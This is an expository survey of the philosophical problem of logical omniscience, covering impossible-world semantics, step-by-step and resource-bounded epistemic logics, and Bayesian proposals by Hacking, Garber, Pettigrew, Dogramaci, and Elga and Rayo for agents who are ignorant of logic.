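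According to the theorem, no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence X it contains X or ¬X.
- No world is blatantly impossible, meaning that no world contains a blatantly inconsistent set.

Without the first condition, Alice is omniscient, and without the third, she may treat as open a world where it is both raining and not raining. The second comes from the ordinary idea of a possible world, where every sentence of the language or its negation is true. Bjerring keeps this condition to study inconsistency separately from incompleteness.

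The proof treats a world as a set of sentences built with ¬ and →, which are enough to define the other connectives. It relies on a familiar fact about such sets. A set is consistent if it contains exactly one of X and ¬X for every X, and contains X → Y exactly when it lacks X or contains Y. (Count the basic sentences in the set as true and all others as false, and everything in the set comes out true.) An impossible world must therefore break one of these two rules. If it is complete, it can do so in only three ways:

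1. It contains both X and ¬X, which is already a contradiction.
2. It contains X → Y and X but lacks Y. Being complete, it contains ¬Y, and modus ponens yields Y.
3. It lacks X → Y, although it also lacks X or contains Y. Being complete, it contains ¬(X → Y), together with ¬X or Y. Bjerring allows the agent to infer both X and ¬Y from ¬(X → Y) in one step, and one of these contradicts what is already there.

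One step is enough in every case, so every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible. Allowing the agent two or three easy steps does not avoid this result, since she can then rule out even more.

Completeness matters because it can turn a subtle inconsistency into a blatant one. Any complete world that extends the subtly inconsistent set p, p → q, q → r, ¬r must contain q or ¬q. If it contains q, it contains the set q, q → r, ¬r. If it contains ¬q, it contains the set p, p → q, ¬q. Both sets are blatantly inconsistent, so the contradiction is now one step away instead of two.

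Bjerring proves the theorem for propositional logic and expects similar results for stronger logics. The nine worlds where Alice's digit is not a 7 show why. Her computation can be written as a proof of φ in which each line follows from earlier lines by a single step. A complete world that contains the axioms and ¬φ also contains each line of the proof or its negation. The first line whose negation is in the world follows from lines that are also in the world, so one step exposes the contradiction.

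### Worlds that leave questions open

Bjerring thinks completeness is the most promising of the three conditions to give up. The set p, p → q, q → r, ¬r can then be a world by itself, with q undetermined. But some partial worlds leave too much undetermined. Suppose "X and Y" is true at a world and every other sentence is undetermined. A minimally rational agent should be able to rule this world out, since it leaves X undetermined, along with obvious truths such as X → X.

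Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that one natural remedy, requiring each world to contain every trivial consequence of its sentences, restores omniscience even if worlds are partial. A consequence is trivial if the agent's rules can derive it in at most n steps, for some small n. If a world contains the premises of a long derivation, it must contain the next line, because that line is one step away. It must then contain the line after that, and so on to the conclusion. The same argument applies directly to beliefs, without any worlds. An agent who believes the premises and everything that follows trivially from her beliefs must also believe the conclusion.

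Some logicians instead close impossible worlds under a logic weaker than classical logic. An agent in such a model still believes everything that follows from its beliefs in the weaker logic, which is hardly more realistic. The approach also misdescribes a computer program that generates classical proofs until it runs out of time, since every step it takes is classical.

An agent who is not omniscient must therefore miss something trivial. Jago accepts this in later work, but holds that it is never determinate which trivial consequence she misses, just as nobody can say which sample in a gradual series of colours is the last red one. Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing an agent who believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and who can apply modus ponens just once. The only trivial consequence of her beliefs is p₂, so she must miss p₂. Yet if asked whether p₂ is true, she can immediately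 answer "yes".

### What Alice believes after n steps

According to Bjerring and Skipper, the question prompts her to infer p₂, and she answers from the resulting state of belief. She is competent because she can reach the trivial consequences of her beliefs, whether or not she already believes them. Rasmussen had argued in 2015 that the only closure principle that holds for a bounded agent's knowledge is the empty one that she knows what she knows, but that a good model must still preserve her competence.

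The logic expresses this ability with an operator ⟨n⟩. The formula ⟨n⟩□X means that the agent believes X after some chain of up to n steps of reasoning. Its truth conditions start from a structure with impossible worlds, whose lists may be as incomplete or inconsistent as the modeller likes, and a set of inference rules:

1. An *n-expansion* of an impossible world is another impossible world. Its list includes the whole of the first list, and it adds only sentences that the rules can derive from the first list within n steps. A possible world is its own only n-expansion, because it already contains all its consequences.
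2. To reason for up to n steps, the agent replaces each marked world with one of its n-expansions.
3. ⟨n⟩□X is true if some choice of replacements makes X true at every marked world.

Suppose that Alice's only rule is modus ponens and that she marks two worlds. One is a possible world where p, q and r are all true. The other is an impossible world u, whose list contains only p, p → q and q → r. She believes these three sentences because they are true at both worlds, but she does not believe q or r, because u lacks them. One step of modus ponens can add q to the list of u, but adding r takes a second step.

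| Sentence | Believed now | Believed after some one step | Believed after some two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| q | no | yes | yes |
| r | no | no | yes |

In an ordinary Kripke structure, she would believe q and r from the start. A bare list of her beliefs could leave out both, but it would not show that she can reach q in fewer steps than r.

Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem is that if a conclusion follows from some premises in n steps, an agent can reach it in n steps plus the sum of the steps she needs to reach each premise. For example, if she needs one step to believe p and two to believe p → q, she can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. Two special cases replace the principles that made Alice omniscient. The replacement for axiom K is that an agent who believes X → Y and X can believe Y after one step, provided that modus ponens is among her rules. The replacement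 for necessitation is that she can believe a theorem after n steps if it has an n-step proof.

The same logic handles the digit of pi. If one of Alice's marked worlds lists only the axioms, ⟨n⟩□φ is false until n reaches the length of the shortest derivation of φ. With different lists she might reach φ in fewer steps, for instance if a friend has told her the digit. The theorem sets only an upper limit on how many steps she needs.

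It also leaves out the effort of finding a derivation. ⟨n⟩□X is true whenever some chain of n steps leads to X, even if Alice would try thousands of other chains first. This matters a great deal for a theorem whose proof she has yet to discover, but hardly at all for the digit, because her program determines what she does next.

Another difficulty is that the lists never shrink. When Alice finishes her computation, the world where the digit is a 3 also contains "the digit is a 7", and she still marks it. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open how she should respond to a contradiction, so that the modeller can supply rules from whichever logic seems right.

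The growing lists cause more trouble for introspection. Alice can have beliefs about her own reasoning, such as the belief that n steps would settle the digit. But suppose she marks only u, and ¬□q is also on its list. At first she correctly believes that she does not believe q. She then takes one step and comes to believe q. Since ¬□q is still on the list, she still believes that she does not believe q, which is now false.

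Mai (2024) has since proposed a similar dynamic logic with impossible worlds.

### Earlier logics of reasoning in time

Bjerring and Skipper took the idea of counting steps from step logic, also known as active logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis began to develop in 1986. Reasoning in step logic takes place at numbered moments. An agent who believes X and X → Y at moment t believes Y at moment t + 1. If Alice starts with p, p → q and q → r at moment 0, she believes q at moment 1 and r at moment 2. She also has a belief about which moment it is, which changes as she reasons. This lets her account for the time her reasoning takes, as she must if she has a deadline.

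The dynamic operators come from H. N. Duc's work in the 1990s, in which the agent does not draw conclusions automatically. Duc objected that weakening the axioms of epistemic logic avoids omniscience only by giving up much of what we ordinarily mean by knowledge. Duc instead wanted axioms under which an agent who knows the premises of a valid rule will know its conclusion if she thinks hard enough, though she might not bother to. Duc also considered computation time, and pointed out that an agent who needs ten units of time to find an answer will not necessarily have it ten units from now, because she may not have been asked for it.

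### Charging for each inference

People find modus tollens, which leads from X → Y and ¬Y to ¬X, harder than modus ponens, but each counts as one step under Bjerring and Skipper's operator. In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019) specify the resources, such as time and memory, that each rule uses, and limit how much of each resource the agent has. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, had already added resource use to a step-by-step logic with impossible worlds.

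The 2019 model combines two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast and slow. The agent ranks worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. In fast thinking, the agent takes in new information by moving the worlds where it is true above all the others, which uses no capacity. In slow thinking, the agent applies rules of inference one at a time, and each application uses up capacity.

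In the main example, Jill is thinking about surgery. The world she finds most plausible contains three relevant facts: 90% of patients survive the first month, the surgery is safe, and if 90% survive then 10% die. It does not contain the conclusion that 10% die. Psychologists have found that people judge a risk differently when they hear about survival than when they hear about deaths. Jill can apply modus ponens, which replaces this world with one that contains the conclusion. This uses 3 of her 15 units of time and 2 of her 9 units of memory, leaving 12 and 7. She can apply the rule four times at this rate, but a fifth application would need one more unit of memory than she has left.

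Inference can also remove worlds. Solaki and colleagues allow no world to contain both X and ¬X. If a world contains only q, q → r and ¬r, modus ponens would add r and create a contradiction, so they remove the world from the model instead. A similar treatment of Alice would remove the nine worlds with wrong digits as her computation ruled them out. Halpern and Pucella's method for impossible worlds uses a single test to discard worlds, and this approach would divide that test into steps that each require a set amount of effort.

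Solaki and colleagues cite experiments on the relative difficulty of rules, but leave it to psychologists to find the right units and values for how much effort each rule takes.

### Inference with a perfect memory

*A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) models an agent who holds explicit beliefs in working memory and background knowledge in long-term memory. Four mental operations change her explicit beliefs: perceiving something, forgetting it, joining two beliefs with "and", and inferring Y from X. An inference succeeds if she explicitly believes X and has background knowledge that X implies Y.

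In an example of these operations, two robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person who signals with a coloured light. Both know that red means the person needs help, but only Anne knows that green means the person wants to rest. When the light turns red, both come to believe that it is red, but neither yet believes that the person needs help. They need one inference to form that belief, and further inferences before each believes that the other believes it. When the light turns green, the matching inference leads Anne to believe that the person wants to rest, but does not change Bob's beliefs.

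Logics of time-bounded reasoning also describe how an agent forms beliefs by applying rules. Balbiani and colleagues claim that their logic has an advantage because its language names the operations, so one can prove within the logic which beliefs a given sequence of operations will produce.

However, the number of operations is a poor measure of how hard the reasoning is, because background knowledge satisfies S5 and is therefore closed under consequence. If Alice knows p → q and q → r in the background, she also knows p → r, so she can infer r from p in a single step. If her worlds satisfy arithmetic, she can likewise infer φ from α in a single step, however long the computation.

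Explicit belief is less demanding than background knowledge, but the model represents each explicit belief by the set of worlds where it is true. Every tautology is true at all worlds, so an agent who comes to believe one trivial tautology believes them all. Pettigrew's student, for example, would then believe Peirce's law without needing a truth table.

### A complexity test for omniscience

Most step-by-step logics leave the modeller to choose how long a derivation must be before a competent agent can miss its conclusion. In 2009, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for omniscience that does not require this choice. A logic's agents do not count as omniscient if a single method can take any assertion of the form "X is known" that is valid in the logic and find a proof of X in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the assertion's length.

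Ordinary epistemic logics fail the standard unless P = NP. By necessitation, "X is known" is valid for every tautology X, and this assertion is barely longer than X. A method that met the standard would therefore find a proof of every tautology in polynomial time. Running the method on a formula and checking whether a proof arrived in time would then decide whether the formula was a tautology, so P would equal NP.

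Justification logics pass the test. In these logics, an assertion of knowledge has the form t:X, where the term t records how the agent justifies X. If X has only long proofs, t is also long, so the agent can't claim to know X without giving a long justification.

The length of the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" grows only with the number of digits in n, while known methods of computing the digit take time at least roughly proportional to n. The test detects this kind of mismatch between a short claim and a long justification. But a polynomial bound constrains only infinite families of sentences, so the test cannot show whether Alice should already know one particular digit.

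### Limits on nesting and on evidence

Some logics for bounded agents allow unlimited deduction but restrict agents in other ways. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of belief about belief an agent can handle. A sentence about arithmetic has depth 0, "Alice knows it" has depth 1, "Bob knows that Alice knows it" has depth 2, and so on. Each agent also has a depth, and can know only sentences of that depth or less. When a public announcement has depth d, each agent deep enough to take it in loses d levels of depth.

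This limit matters in the muddy children puzzle, in which k children in a group have mud on their foreheads and each child can see every forehead except her own. A parent announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows she is muddy. A muddy child can work out the answer from what the others would have concluded by now. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and know that she has it.

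Bounding depth does not let the logic represent Alice's ignorance of the digit. Axiom K still holds, and both α and φ have depth 0, so even an agent of depth 0 who knows the axioms knows the digit.

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) models agents who need resources to access evidence. Its examples include a robot that explores a network and uses resources on every connection it travels along, and an observer who watches a device print a binary sequence and needs time n to see n digits. Once an agent has a piece of evidence, it needs no further resources to get whatever follows from it.

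Majer and colleagues allow tautologies to require resources, since a hard mathematical proof can take substantial resources. But their framework cannot represent a harder proof as requiring more. It represents all tautologies by the same proposition, the one that is true in every state, so they all require the same resources. That proposition follows from any evidence, so an agent with enough resources for even one piece of evidence also has enough for every tautology.

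Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev (2024), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents*, state that their agents are perfect reasoners who pay only for answers from a reliable source. In one example, two countries have budgets of 15 and 10. Neither can afford a telescope that costs 20, but they can build one together by paying 10 each. Asking about a tautology costs nothing, and equivalent questions cost the same. Alice's only open questions are about arithmetic, so she would have nothing to buy.

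### No confidence before the proof

Alice is trying to find out whether 87,653 is prime by dividing it by primes. If each division counts as one step, she starts nine steps away from establishing that 87,653 is not prime, and after eight divisions she is one step away. A dynamic logic can represent each of these states and the order in which she passes through them. If it also assigns an amount of effort to each step, as Solaki and colleagues do, it can record how much effort each division took.

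It cannot represent how her credence should change along the way, and the number of remaining steps cannot stand in for that credence. Each of the first eight divisions brings her closer to the proof that 87,653 is composite, yet each should lower her credence that it is composite. She also cannot tell how many steps remain. After eight divisions, a prime of about this size would look the same to her, and showing that it was prime would take another 54 divisions.

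The plausibility ranking in the model of Solaki and colleagues comes closest to a measure of confidence. Alice could rank the worlds where 87,653 is composite above those where it is prime. But applying a rule only expands or removes worlds, and an expanded world takes the rank of a world it came from. A failed division would therefore not make the surviving composite worlds any less plausible. A ranking also has no numbers to compare with a price. Alice can rank her ten possible digits as equally plausible, but she cannot work out from the tie whether 50 cents is too much for a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. Solaki and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their logic to later work, and *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (Skipper and Bjerring 2022) extends the operator ⟨n⟩ from beliefs to credences.

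## Changing Bayesian probability to allow ignorance of logic

Step-by-step logics don't assign Alice a credence in φ while she is still working, and the laws of probability require her credence to be 0 or 1. Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* discusses a case much like Alice's, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To obey the laws of probability, she would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposes that people's probabilities should only have to respect the logical facts they know.

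### Obeying only the logic one knows

Hacking leaves alone the law that no credence is negative and makes the other two depend on the agent's knowledge:

- If she knows that A is a logical truth, her credence in A must be 1.
- If she knows that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in "A or B" must be the sum of her credences in A and in B.

Alice then has to satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only when she knows that A implies B. She can therefore give a credence of 0.5 to each parity of the googolth digit of pi without giving at least 0.5 to "I will win a billion dollars", because she doesn't know which parity contradicts arithmetic.

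Pettigrew works out in detail the weaker betting argument that these weaker laws need. A world is *personally possible* for someone if nothing she has observed, learned or reasoned through has ruled it out. A set of bets now shows that she is irrational only if it loses her money in every personally possible world. Alice has ten such worlds, one for each digit. Selling a one-dollar ticket on φ for 10 cents no longer shows that she is irrational, because it loses her money in only one of them. But if she would pay 30 cents for a ticket on φ and 90 cents for a ticket on ¬φ, buying both loses her 20 cents in all ten worlds, so those prices are still irrational.

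Pettigrew gives a parallel argument about accuracy. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Credences of 0.3 in φ and 0.9 in ¬φ have a total inaccuracy of 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30 if φ is true, and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 if it is false. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 do better in both cases, with 1.28 and 0.08. No other credences do better than 0.1 and 0.9 in both cases. But if only logically possible worlds counted and φ were true, credences of 1 and 0 would be more accurate in every world, so the usual version of the argument leads to logical omniscience.

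Both arguments support the same norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. Credences satisfy this norm if and only if they come from some weighting of the personally possible worlds. Each weight is zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and the credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

How much this requires depends on how much logic the agent has noticed. Pettigrew's example uses three sentences, which in Alice's case could be "the digit is a 3", "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3 or a 7". If she has not yet noticed how they are related, all eight combinations of true and false are possible worlds for her. She can then have any three credences, even if the third is lower than the other two. Once she sees that the third sentence is the disjunction of the first two, only four worlds remain, and her credence in it must be at least as high as her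 credence in each of the others and no higher than their sum. Once she also notices that the digit can't be both a 3 and a 7, three worlds remain, and her credence in the third sentence must equal that sum.

The norm requires nothing more, so Alice may give each digit 0.1 or put all her weight on the digit being a 3. Equal weights look natural, but they depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Equal weights for "a 7" and "not a 7" would give φ a credence of 0.5.

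### Learning that a theory implies what is already known

Ignorance of logic also causes a problem for the Bayesian account of scientific evidence. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century about a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained the drift. Let h be the theory and e the drift. On the Bayesian account, e supports h if P(h | e), the probability of h given e, is greater than P(h). But Einstein was already certain of e, so P(e) was 1. Then P(h | e) = P(h and e)/P(e) = P(h), so on this account the drift did not support his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem, known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980.

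Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), blames the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein discovered in 1915 that h implies e. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as she thought of h, so she would have had nothing to discover. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested that someone who learns the implication should set P(e | h) to 1 and adjust her other credences to fit. Garber points out that this changes nothing here, because P(e | h) is already 1 for anyone certain of e.

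Garber's own solution is to add "h implies e" to the agent's language as a new basic sentence, written h ⊢ e. The laws of probability take account only of how sentences are built from basic ones with "not", "and" and "or", so they leave her free to give h ⊢ e any credence. Garber thinks of a Bayesian model as a hand-held calculator for one problem, which needs to contain only the sentences that matter to that problem. To make the new symbol behave like implication, Garber adds a rule called K*:

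P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

Under this rule, a version of modus ponens for credences, the agent gives no credence to the case where A is true and A implies B but B is false. Garber proves that the rule does not require logical omniscience. Some coherent credences satisfy K* and leave the agent uncertain about every sentence of the form A ⊢ B, except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

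Here is Garber's numerical example for a physicist who is certain of e:

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

She starts with a credence of 0.4 in the theory h. When she derives e from h, only the first column is left, and her credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Her confidence rises because she has discovered that h implies the old evidence e.

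The rise comes from the numbers in the table, which K* does not require. If the entries for "h is true" were 0.1 and 0.3, and both entries for "h is false" were 0.3, the totals for h and for the implication would be the same, but discovering the implication would lower her credence in h from 0.4 to 0.25. Learning the implication raises her confidence in h only if she thought the implication more likely given that h is true than given that h is false. Garber tried to describe in general when one ought to think so and found no illuminating answer.

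In Alice's case, the theory is α and the sentence it may imply is φ. She is certain of α, so K* only requires her credence in φ to be at least as high as her credence in α ⊢ φ. The same holds for ¬φ and α ⊢ ¬φ. She is also sure that the axioms settle the digit, so her credences in the two implications add up to at least 1. Her credences in φ and ¬φ add up to exactly 1, so P(φ) must equal P(α ⊢ φ). K* doesn't determine how likely she should think it is that the axioms imply φ, but if she thinks it 10% likely, her credence in φ is 0.1, and it rises to 1 when the program prints a 7.

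Garber's agent can also be confident that A implies B and that B implies C but doubt that A implies C. Garber lists several rules against such gaps, but warns that each one leaves the agent less freedom in what she believes and brings her closer to omniscience. K* alone doesn't even ensure that ⊢ means implication, since reading A ⊢ B as "A and B" also satisfies it. The laws of probability still require certainty about tautologies, so Pettigrew's logic student must be certain of Peirce's law before she draws up the truth table. She may doubt only the separate sentence that (p → q) → p implies p.

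Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), separates several problems that are all called the problem of old evidence. One objection is that Garber explains how the discovery of an implication supports a theory, when the original question was how the evidence supports it. If Einstein had built the theory to fit Mercury's orbit, he would have known from the start that it implied the orbit. Garber accepts that Einstein's confidence would not have risen in that case, but many people would still call the orbit evidence for the theory. Eells also describes evidence that scientists learned after they had formulated a theory. Long afterward, they are certain of both the evidence and the implication, yet the evidence still supports the theory. Garber sets this version aside because he assumes that something like a counterfactual will solve it, on which evidence e supports theory h if learning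 e would have raised one's confidence in h, had one not already known e.

Van Fraassen (1988) criticized Garber's response but considered it the leading candidate for a solution. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, kept the general approach but used weaker assumptions. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that no solution of this kind can work and that ordinary Bayesianism can solve the problem. Whether or not Garber explains Einstein's reasoning, his new sentences let a Bayesian be unsure whether one sentence implies another.

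### Updating on a computation

Garber's physicist already has a credence in the sentence she learns is true. Pettigrew argues that logical learning doesn't always work this way. Suppose someone has credences in h, e and a third sentence, "h implies e", but doesn't yet understand how the third relates to the other two. To learn what "h implies e" means, she has to rule out only the world where it and h are true but e is false. None of her three sentences is false in that world and true in all the others, so she can't do this by learning that one of them is true.

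Pettigrew therefore lets the agent directly remove the worlds she has ruled out and scale up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. Pettigrew calls this *superconditioning*, and shows that anyone who plans to update in another way is vulnerable to a series of bets, some before the learning and some after, that loses money in every personally possible world. Garber's sentences are still necessary for old evidence, because someone certain of e already gives no weight to worlds where h is true and e is false, so removing them would not change her credence in h.

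This approach handles Alice's attempt to find out whether 87,653 is prime. Suppose her starting weights roughly match how common each kind of number is near 87,653.

| Possibility | At the start | After eight divisions | After the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a prime factor of 19 or less | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| It is composite, with no prime factor of 19 or less | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1 |
| It is prime | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 |

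The first eight divisions rule out the first possibility. Dividing the other two weights by their sum, 0.17, gives the next column. None of the logics of belief in the previous two sections can describe these changes in credence.

The result does depend on the weights Alice starts with. Suppose she has a credence of 0.09 in "87,653 is prime" but has not assigned credences to the specific ways it could be composite. Her weights for those ways could then be any that add up to 0.91. Eight failed divisions make her certain that the number is prime if all of that 0.91 belongs to small factors, and leave her credence at 0.09 if none of it does. Superconditioning permits both results and everything in between.

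### When ignorance of logic is a fault

Norms that allow Alice to be ignorant of the digit might also seem to excuse someone who never bothers to reason. Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking had already suggested, uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose a person will soon make a decision, and can first get and update on some information without giving anything up. Given her present credences, she should expect to decide at least as well with the information as without it, and strictly better if there is some chance that it would change her choice for the better.

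Pettigrew compares the cost of a computation with its expected gain. Suppose someone offers Alice, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. Her credence in φ is 0.1, so the ticket is worth 10 cents to her and she will turn it down. If she runs the program first, there is a 10% chance that she finds a 7, buys the ticket and makes 50 cents. Running the program is therefore worth 5 cents to her. She ought to run it if it costs less than that, and can reasonably skip it if it costs more. Pettigrew proves a similar result for accuracy, so Alice may have a reason to compute the digit even when no money is at stake. How much effort she should put into it then depends on how much she values being accurate.

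This makes blame depend on the person. A teacher who has derived de Morgan's laws a hundred times has no excuse for doubting them, but a first-year student may have one, because deriving them would take the student far more effort. Pettigrew also uses the theorem to recover what is right about logical omniscience. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would be obliged to learn every logical truth, but not every empirical truth, because making observations would still take effort.

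But the expected gain depends on Alice's credences, which may be unreasonable. Suppose Alice were certain, without having computed anything, that the digit is a 3. Personal Probabilism permits this. She would also be certain that φ is false, so she would expect to learn nothing new from the program, and Good's theorem would give her no reason to run it. We can therefore use the theorem to criticize people for not computing only if they already have reasonable doubts.

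### Whether the weaker norms demand anything

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) raises a more general worry about this kind of repair. Its target is a norm proposed by Robbie Williams that resembles Pettigrew's but uses *doxastically possible* worlds, those that might be actual as far as the agent is concerned. A logic student may follow a correct proof and be certain of its premises, yet still doubt its conclusion. Under Williams's norm, she has done nothing wrong as long as she can truthfully say that, for her, the conclusion might be false.

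Dogramaci suspects that every apparent violation can be explained away like this. Suppose someone gives a credence of a half to rain tomorrow, a half to snow and three quarters to "rain or snow". If she thought that rain and snow excluded each other, her credence in "rain or snow" would be too low. But we make better sense of her by supposing that she thinks it might do both, in which case her credences are fine. If we always infer what people consider possible from their credences, no one will ever count as violating the norm.

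Pettigrew replies that whether a person has ruled out a world depends on what she has observed and worked out, not on her credences. Reasoning normally affects both the worlds she has ruled out and her credences, but it can affect one without the other. For example, someone may prove a formula many times and, through some malfunction, still have a credence of 0.5 in it. She has ruled out every world where the formula is false, so she violates the norm.

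This answers the charge that nobody could ever violate the norm. But what the norm requires now depends heavily on what it takes to rule out a world, which Pettigrew leaves open. Dogramaci describes what happens if too many worlds are ruled out. Suppose the logic a person accepts determines which worlds are possible for her. Alice accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic, so this rules out every world with the wrong digit, and she is logically omniscient again. Pettigrew suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's work on steps of reasoning might supply the missing account.

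Even a moderate answer can require too much. Suppose that Alice shows, by a separate argument on each of nine days, that the digit is not 0, not 1 and so on for every digit except 7, but never puts the results together. Each argument has ruled out one of her ten possible worlds, so φ is true in the only world left, and Personal Probabilism requires her to be certain of φ. This seems to be a counterexample to Pettigrew's claim that a sentence can't become true in all of a person's possible worlds without her realising it.

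Dogramaci prefers to return to Hacking's appeal to knowledge, with two changes. The norms apply to what a person is in a position to know, since otherwise she could escape them by refusing to form beliefs. They also apply only to sentences that she is considering or ought to consider, because nobody should have to think about trivial consequences. For example, someone who believes that she is next to a grizzly cub, and that anyone next to a grizzly cub is in danger, ought to consider whether she is in danger.

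Hacking's laws describe a person's credences at one time. Dogramaci argues that the more basic norms are dynamic, meaning that they tell people how to revise their credences by reasoning. They include these three:

- If she is considering a sentence and has evidence that puts her in a position to know it, she must give it a credence of 1 because of that evidence.
- If she can know that A is not true without B, and her credence in B is lower than her credence in A, she must raise the one or lower the other.
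- If she can know that exactly one of several sentences is true, she must revise her credences in them so that they add up to 1.

If a detective knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, the detective's credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt must add up to 1.

Dogramaci assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step but not a remote consequence for which they have no proof. Alice therefore has to be certain of φ only once she has run the program. Before that, her credences in the ten digits must add up to 1, but no norm on the list determines how she should divide her credence among them. Dogramaci would like to add norms that limit when high credence is acceptable, but finds them hard to state. For example, if God picked a real number at random, one could reasonably be certain that it wasn't 42 without knowing that it wasn't. Dogramaci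 also leaves out conditional credence and so doesn't explain why eight failed divisions should make Alice more confident that 87,653 is prime.

### Several credence functions in one person

Each of these repairs represents Alice by a single set of credences. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that no single set can represent her as competent without also representing her as logically omniscient. A competent reasoner is at least as sure of an obvious consequence as of what it follows from. As in Bjerring and Skipper's argument about trivial consequences, this holds at each step of a proof, so Alice must be at least as sure of φ as of the axioms.

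Elga and Rayo therefore give one person several credence functions, each fully coherent, and let the situation determine which one guides her choice. They call the list of situations and their functions an *access table*. In their example, someone is stuck on a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. She knows how to spell "dreamt" and would see at once that it fits if anyone mentioned it. When the word comes to mind, she acts on a function that gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling. While she stares at the blanks, she acts on another function that does not. In each situation, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to that situation's function.

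Competence then becomes a property of the whole table, because no single function has to get every case right. In any situation, the words "not", "and" and "or" must work normally for the sentences the person is attending to, but they may go wrong for other sentences. For example, someone who is thinking about "it is sunny" and "it is windy" can't be more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of "it is sunny".

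A bet illustrates how this works. Professor Moriarty offers Watson, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance, so at first he gives it a fair chance of being true. He begins by attending to "S" and "not W", which makes it obvious to him when "S and not W" is true, and every function in his table conditionalizes on that information. Next he sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is. He works through the rest in the same way and finds that the last part is true exactly when W is, and that the middle part rules out S and W both being true. Now every function in his table gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet.

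Elga and Rayo treat each of these steps as a decision. Watson could have analysed a new part of the sentence, gone back over an old part or thought about a childhood memory, and he should choose whichever has the highest expected utility at that moment. Elga and Rayo therefore compare the drawbacks and benefits of each step of thinking, whereas Pettigrew compared those of a whole inquiry. Their approach could lead to a regress, because working out what to think about next is itself thinking that takes effort. They acknowledge this and suggest that at some point a person must simply pick.

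Their model covers only "not", "and" and "or", but suppose someone extended it to arithmetic. Alice could then price her ticket using a function that gives φ a probability of 0.1. As she ran the program, each step would add information to her table, until every function gave φ a probability of 1. However, she starts out with an access table, and nothing requires 0.1 instead of 0.7. The requirement of competence can also be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a card player knows that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52 and of the ace of hearts 1/52. The model requires her to give "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52, but by everyday standards, a player who was slightly off would not be irrational.

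Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, applies the same idea to old evidence and argues that fragmentation solves that problem as well.

### Ignorance of what a sentence says

All the functions in an access table are coherent and defined over ordinary possible worlds. Elga and Rayo can still allow Alice to give φ a probability of 0.1, even though the 87,653rd digit of pi is the same in every possible world, because her functions measure the probability that a *sentence* is true. In some possible worlds, people use the same words with different meanings, and the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is false.

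Robert Stalnaker, who along with David Lewis pioneered the idea of fragmentation, developed this view of logical ignorance as uncertainty about what sentences mean. If the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds where it is true, all mathematical truths have the same content, the set of all worlds. Nobody can fail to believe that content, so Alice has no mathematical fact left to learn. But she may not know that a particular sentence expresses it. This is a contingent fact about language, so she can be unsure of it without violating any law of probability.

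Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* explains why this is less strange than it sounds. A man outside in a T-shirt is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but he might still say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit", which is the same temperature. He is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale, not the weather. Similarly, someone who has never learned the word "dodecahedron" might say that she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces.

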